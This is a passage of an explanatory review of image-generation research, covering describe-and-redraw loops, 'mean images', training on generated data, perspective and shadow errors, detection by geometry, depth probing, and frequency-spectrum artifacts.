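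Loops can also probe which objects a closed system associates with each other. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five-round loops in which GPT-4o described a picture and DALL-E 3 redrew it from the description. When a picture showed a single object, that object disappeared or changed 26.4 per cent of the time. Of 400 pairs of objects placed side by side, 246 failed to stay together in at least one of three tries. How long a pair lasted was almost uncorrelated with how similar the objects were in meaning (0.05), but it correlated at about 0.5 between systems from different companies. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to associations learned in training, though similar habits of description could also contribute.

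When pictures of people are repeatedly described and redrawn, the people can drift toward looking female, the opposite of the male default in portraits of occupations. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested such loops with activities and emotions. The people became younger in both cases and, mainly for emotions, more often looked female.

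### Whether these are "mean images"

The loop experiment seems to fit Steyerl's argument about generated images. Steyerl found personal photographs in LAION-5B, asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl" and got an unflattering portrait. In Steyerl's account, the portrait shows how society, filtered through the web, sees a person, and it has the authority of a photograph although no camera recorded that face and it expresses a norm. According to e-flux, a generated "American citizen" matches no possible citizen but still sets a standard for real ones. The critic Terry Nguyen, writing about Steyerl's book *Medium Hot*, describes generators as drawing on a pool of digital sameness. The loop experiment supports part of this, because the pictures became generic even though the starting prompts were unusual and no user asked for anything generic.

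The endpoints are not literal averages, though, because the loop's pictures are sharp and a pixel average of lighthouses and kitchens would be a blur. They also need not be at the centre of the data, or even common in it. If lighthouses made up only 40 per cent of the collection in the example, and the describer were vague about half of the kitchens and a tenth of the lighthouses, lighthouses would still make up 77 per cent of the pictures in the long run. A motif can become dominant because a 50-word description preserves it, as happened with the checkerboards in the human chains. Steyerl's point about norms holds up better than the comparison with averages, and it fits Steyerl's own observation that the pictures drift towards extremes.

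Steyerl also asks "Whose mean? Which one?", and Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026), in *Diffusion Mental Averages*, give a partial answer by computing one. Their method makes many runs of the same model agree on a single picture:

1. Start 1,000 runs with one prompt and different noise.
2. At each step, record the activity of a layer in the middle of the denoiser, which mostly encodes what the picture shows, and average it over all runs.
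3. Adjust each noisy picture until its own activity is close to that average, then denoise it by one step.
4. Repeat this through roughly the first half of the 20 steps, then finish the pictures normally.

The runs end on nearly the same sharp picture after about ten hours of computing on one graphics card. Averaging the 1,000 finished pictures in compressed form gives a blur. On ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, the sharp averages scored 1.00 and the blurred ones −2.26. The sharp averages were also closer to the individual samples, with an average CLIP distance of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the blurred ones.

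Even this average tends to show the dominant kind of picture. The average "fan" is an electric fan, and other kinds appear only when the researchers sort the samples into groups and average each group separately. The average "freedom" is the Statue of Liberty. In four versions of Stable Diffusion, the average "Italy" is a Venetian canal, but the average "soldier" is a man in two versions, fairly gender-neutral in a third and a female anime cadet in the fourth. The people who adapt a model therefore influence its average pictures, so these pictures can't reflect society alone. The method also used guidance, which makes the samples less varied before the researchers average them.

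### Training on generated pictures

The loop experiment can't show what happens when AI trains on its own output, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents it as a clue. The weights of both models stayed fixed in the loop, whereas training on generated pictures changes the weights and passes any loss to the next model. Hintze and colleagues cite work by Ilia Shumailov and others, who found that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rare kinds of content first.

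Suppose each new model reproduces 90 per cent of the spread of its training pictures, perhaps because guidance narrows its output. If every model trains only on its predecessor's pictures, the tenth has 35 per cent of the original spread. Now suppose half of every training set consists of real photographs. With $v_n$ as the variance of model $n$'s pictures relative to the photographs,

$$v_{n+1}=0.81\left(0.5+0.5\,v_n\right)$$

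The variance settles at 0.68, a spread of about 83 per cent. Including real photographs in the training data stops the decline, but the models' pictures still vary less than those of a model trained on photographs alone.

In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and others trained successive image generators on mixtures of real and generated pictures. They found that the pictures lost quality or variety with each generation of model unless every generation received enough fresh real data. Quentin Bertrand and others proved that repeated retraining stays stable if the first model is already close to the real data and real pictures make up a large enough share of every training set. Their experiments with diffusion models on CIFAR10 and the face collection FFHQ agreed with the proof.

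## Shadows, perspective and fine texture

A loss of variety shows up only in a count over many pictures, but a shadow that falls towards the sun is wrong in a single one. Parallel rails converge in every photograph, and outdoor shadows all come from one sun, whatever shops and tourists choose to photograph. For regularities like these, the world and the photographs in the training data agree, so a model that breaks them has departed from both. (Web collections also contain drawings and collages, which need not follow the rules of a camera.)

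### What perspective and shadows require

Take a camera at the origin with focal length $f$, looking along the $Z$ axis. A point at $(X,Y,Z)$ appears in the picture at $(fX/Z,\,fY/Z)$. If the point moves in a straight line in direction $(a,b,c)$, its place in the picture after $t$ steps is

$$\left(f\,\frac{X+ta}{Z+tc},\; f\,\frac{Y+tb}{Z+tc}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\left(\frac{fa}{c},\,\frac{fb}{c}\right)$$

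as $t$ grows. The starting point drops out, so all lines with the same direction approach the same place, their vanishing point. Lines parallel to the picture itself have $c=0$ and never converge. With $f=1$, suppose the lower edge of a wall starts at $(0,-1,2)$ and the upper edge at $(0,1,2)$, and both run in direction $(1,0,2)$. They appear at first at $(0,-0.5)$ and $(0,0.5)$. After nine steps they are at $(0.45,-0.05)$ and $(0.45,0.05)$, close to their vanishing point at $(0.5,0)$.

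A straight line from the shadow of any point on an object through that point leads to the light source. In a picture lit by one lamp, all such lines must meet at a single point, which is the lamp if it is in view. The sun's rays are practically parallel, so in sunlight the lines meet at a vanishing point. Correct shadows can therefore point in visibly different directions in the picture, as those of fence posts do when the sun is low in front of the camera.

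### Telling generated pictures from real ones by their geometry

In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), the forensics researcher Hany Farid examined pictures from DALL-E 2 and found their buildings and shadows "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". Reflections were often implausible, which Farid attributed to their being rarer in the training data.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested for such faults. They automatically captioned 525,000 photographs of rooms and streets and gave the captions to four generators. An ordinary classifier could usually tell the generated pictures from the real ones by their pixels, so the researchers put together a harder set of pictures on which it did no better than guessing.

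They then trained three classifiers without pixel input. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight line segments, and the third a perspective field, which records how each part of the picture is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5.

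| Hard set | Pixel classifier | Best geometric classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 0.51 | 0.82 (line segments) |
| Outdoor scenes | 0.51 | 0.84 (perspective fields) |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.80 (perspective fields and shadows) |

Across all test sets, AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. They did poorly only on DeepFloyd IF.

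These figures don't measure the share of pictures with a geometric error. Crude measures, such as the number and average length of the lines or the number of shadows, already gave AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75. Generated pictures tend to show less cluttered scenes, and a classifier can use that difference without finding any misplaced lines. But heat maps of what influenced the classifiers highlight visible mistakes, such as two chairs lit from different sides, so real errors probably account for part of the result.

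### Shadows and lamps in models of 2025 and 2026

Farid thought that larger models might eventually get perspective right. Sarkar and colleagues speculated that more data would not be enough and that generators needed a new structure.

The later evidence on perspective consists mostly of examples. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1 whose parallel edges converge on several points. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) reports that Farid still uses vanishing points and shadows to detect generated pictures. Neither source gives an error rate.

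In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed one object's shadow from each of 458 real scenes. They then asked image-editing models to add the shadow back, without specifying which way it should fall. They used a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, to classify the direction of the new shadow as left, down or right, and compared it with the direction of the real one.

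| Model | Correct direction (%) |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 79.0 |
| GPT Image 2 | 73.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 61.0 |
| Chance | 33.3 |

The reader got only 86.8 per cent of real shadows right, so the scores probably understate the editors' ability. People judged 85.9 per cent of FLUX.1 Kontext's shadows to fall in the right direction. Other people, asked to work out the direction from the scene without its shadow, were right 85.7 per cent of the time, so the editor did about as well as people on this coarse test. Nineteen open vision-language models averaged 35.6 per cent on the same question, barely above chance.

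Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, tested light in finer detail. They photographed about 1,000 pairs of indoor scenes with a floor lamp on and off, gave six models one picture from each pair and asked for the other. Dividing the lit picture by the unlit one, pixel by pixel, largely cancels the surface colours and leaves the change the lamp made at each point. The score compares this change in the real and generated pictures, and leaves out the lamp's overall brightness and colour and the camera's exposure. A lower score is better, and its unit is the median distance between a pixel's change and the median change in the picture.

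| Model | Error, turning the lamp on | Error, turning the lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Flux 2 Max | 1.57 | 1.30 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 1.75 | 2.14 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 1.89 |

Küchler and colleagues call the best models remarkably consistent with real physics. Their figures leave out the fifth of each model's pictures with the largest errors, so they make the models look somewhat more accurate than they are. Errors grew where the lamp's light was weak. When Flux 2 Max turned the lamp off, it kept the staircase shadows that the lamp had cast. No model correctly rendered a glass cabinet full of glasses. *Refracting Reality* (2025) found that FLUX either omits the objects behind a transparent one or draws something that doesn't fit the scene.

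Lighting can look plausible and still be wrong. GPT Image 1.5 came first in most categories of *PICABench* (2025), which uses vision-language models as judges, but in the lamp test it had the largest error of the six models when turning the lamp on and the second largest when turning it off. When Küchler and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose the more realistic lighting, it chose Flux 2 Max's picture over the real photograph 72 per cent of the time. People miss errors too. *TerraVis* (2026), an automatic check for physical inconsistencies, found real ones in FLUX.2 dev pictures that three people had given full marks, although it also raised false alarms.

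Both the shadow test and the lamp test start from a real photograph, which fixes the camera, the layout and most of the light. A model that draws a street from a prompt has to determine all of these itself, as the models tested by Sarkar and colleagues did. The newer results show that current models can continue a consistent scene quite well, but not how often they produce one from a prompt alone.

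### Depth and surface direction inside the network

Other researchers have looked for scene information inside the generators. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, tried to recover four properties of each part of a scene: its distance from the camera, the direction its surface faces, its own colour and the light falling on it. They added a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, to a trained generator and trained only those weights to turn a picture into a map of one property. Specialist networks supplied the training targets.

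Stable Diffusion needed very little extra training to produce good maps of surface direction. The adapters enlarged the model by 0.04 per cent, and training on 250 labelled pictures gave credible maps, though 4,000 worked best. On real photographs, the maps had a median error of 12.5 degrees, compared with 13.4 for the specialist network that had supplied the training targets. Their mean error was slightly worse, at 20.3 degrees against 18.9.

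To test whether the adapter had learned the task on its own, Du and colleagues gave the same training to a copy of the network with random weights, and it failed. Later versions of Stable Diffusion 1 also gave better maps than earlier ones. Generators of other types, including GANs and an autoregressive model, contained much of the same information. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) had already shown this for one GAN.

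*Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) went further and turned Stable Diffusion into a dedicated depth estimator, Marigold. According to the later paper *Marigold* (2025), the method retrains only the denoiser, which learns to remove noise from a depth map using the compressed photograph as a second input. Marigold was among the best estimators of its time for depth up to an unknown scale and offset. Its output can show that a chair stands halfway between a table and the wall behind it, but not how many metres away any of them are. *Marigold V2* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion transformers, which newer generators use.

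Current models may not need the extra training. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) teaches a generator through instructions to produce depth maps and object outlines. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) measures depth and surface direction with released editors, unmodified. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* shows depth maps that Nano Banana 2 produced, also without adaptation.

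Du and colleagues used an adapter to recover surface direction from DINOv2, which does not generate pictures, about as accurately as from Stable Diffusion. Depth and surface direction seem to be useful to any network that has learned a lot about photographs, so finding them in a generator does not show that the generator relies on them to make pictures. Du and colleagues say it remains unclear whether it does.

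### How a model can hold depth and still draw wrong shadows

Estimating depth from a photograph is easier than generating a consistent scene, because the photograph is already consistent. A generator starts from noise, which leaves the direction of the light open. The denoiser's first estimate averages over images lit from the left and images lit from the right, and later steps have to settle on one direction across the whole image.

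Suppose a scene has four objects, and the network picks left or right for each shadow independently, with equal probability. Each shadow can look right beside its own object, but all four will agree only one time in eight. Real models should do better because attention layers connect distant parts of the image. If that connection is weak, the shadows would be inconsistent in the way Farid saw in DALL-E 2, much like the patch mosaics that small convolutional networks produce. When a photograph already shows how the scene is lit, as in Morita and colleagues' test, the model has to place only one shadow.

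Correct perspective also requires precise angles. A roof edge that is off by 2 degrees misses a vanishing point 1,000 pixels away by 35 pixels. The typical error in Du and colleagues' maps is 12.5 degrees, so information of that quality would not be enough to draw a building whose lines converge properly.

Training also does little to correct such errors, because turning a thin shadow by a few degrees changes few pixels and therefore adds little to the squared error. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* reports that people are not very sensitive to inconsistent shadows and reflections, so training on human preferences probably doesn't help much either. Conventional computer graphics avoids these errors by calculating each picture from a three-dimensional model of the scene.

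### The power spectrum of real and generated pictures

Photographs also share a regularity in their fine texture. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves, from broad changes between light and dark to differences between neighbouring pixels. Squaring the strength of each wave gives its power. Averaging the power over many pictures, and over all waves of the same fineness, gives a curve that for natural pictures is close to

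$$S(f)\propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha\approx 2$$

where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. The finest possible horizontal or vertical wave, with alternating light and dark pixels, has $f=0.5$. With $\alpha=2$, doubling the frequency divides the power by four. There are four times as many waves around the doubled frequency, so each doubling holds the same total power, and a photograph keeps roughly the same statistics when someone shrinks it.

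The exponent varies between collections. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) measured 2.45 on 100,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels. At that value, frequencies from 0.25 to 0.5 cycles per pixel include about three quarters of the waves but only about 3 per cent of the power. A model can therefore get much of this fine detail wrong with little effect on the pixel values.

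Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, compared generated images with the photographs used to train the generators, taking 1,000 images from each source. The real photographs followed the power law almost exactly, while the generated images departed from it in one or more frequency ranges. They usually had too little power at intermediate frequencies and reproduced diagonal detail poorly. Some generators matched the FFHQ faces well, but those photographs had already lost some fine detail when they were resized for the collection.

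Corvi and colleagues also found regular patterns that no photograph of the scene would contain. They removed the visible content with a denoising filter and averaged what was left over many pictures, so that accidental detail cancelled out. The spectrum showed sharp peaks, whose position depended on how the model enlarges its pictures. Stable Diffusion and similar models denoise a compressed version of the picture, the latent code, which a decoder then enlarges to full size. The peaks lay at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel when the enlargement factor was 4, and at multiples of 1/8 when it was 8.

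Enlargement can create a repeating pattern. For example, inserting a zero after every value turns the flat row 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which repeats every two pixels. The network has to smooth this pattern away, and it may leave a trace. Compression is a second problem, because the latent code in Stable Diffusion 1 has only one forty-eighth as many numbers as the full picture, so the decoder has to invent much of the finest detail.

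The denoising process may be a third cause, because fine detail has so little power that noise hides it until the last few steps. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that generated pictures differ more from real ones at finer levels of detail, are usually smoother, and get closer to real pictures with more denoising steps.

One kind of pattern came from the training data. Two of the models were trained on bedroom photographs that had all been saved as JPEG files at quality 75. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid, and both models reproduced it. One of them works directly on pixels, so its grid can't come from enlarging a latent code. Models trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible, did not produce one. The bedroom models matched their training data in this respect, so their pictures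 contained a pattern that real bedrooms don't have.

Recent studies still find that generated pictures depart from the natural frequency spectrum, but there is less evidence on the newest commercial models. *CSFlow* (2026) connects the cartoonish look of some generated pictures with weak power at middle and high frequencies. Its method accounts for the human eye's sensitivity to different frequencies, and it reduced the error at every frequency, most of all between 1/32 and 1/8 cycle per pixel. Adamkiewicz and colleagues instead describe a shift towards high frequencies. Spectra seem to vary by generator, and smoothness is not a reliable sign that a picture was generated. Resizing or strong compression can hide the regular peaks in the spectrum, so they are easier to find in files straight from a model than in pictures from social media.

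Researchers now treat the spectrum as something to design. *Spectrum Matching* (2026), for example, proposes giving the latent code a power-law spectrum flatter than that of photographs, to make denoising easier.

### Learned scenes or learned correlations

The generators may have learned how scenes are built, with surfaces at certain distances and light from a certain direction, or they may have learned which patterns of pixels go together. The recovered depth maps and the newer lighting tests favour the first reading. The failures with reflections and glass favour the second, especially if Farid is right that these failures result from rarity in the data.

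The power spectrum is weak evidence about whether models represent scenes. It depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, so a model that had learned only those correlations could in principle match it perfectly. Models still don't match it, but the mismatch seems to come from enlargement, compression and denoising, which don't bear on that question.

Even the shadow test is inconclusive. Many scenes contain other shadows, so a model that has only learned that shadows in one picture point the same way could often place the missing one correctly. That rule fails when a lamp stands between two chairs, because their shadows point in opposite directions.

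An experiment could test whether a generator has learned how light works or only that shadows in an image point the same way. Researchers would train it on computer-rendered rooms in which the lamp always stands to one side of all the furniture, then ask it to add shadows in rooms with the lamp in the middle. It would draw each shadow pointing away from the lamp if it had learned how light works, and all of them pointing the same way if it had learned only that shadows agree. The researchers could also use Du and colleagues' method to read the lamp's position out of the network. If they could recover the position accurately but the shadows still pointed the wrong way, the model would be encoding the lamp's position without using it to draw the shadows.
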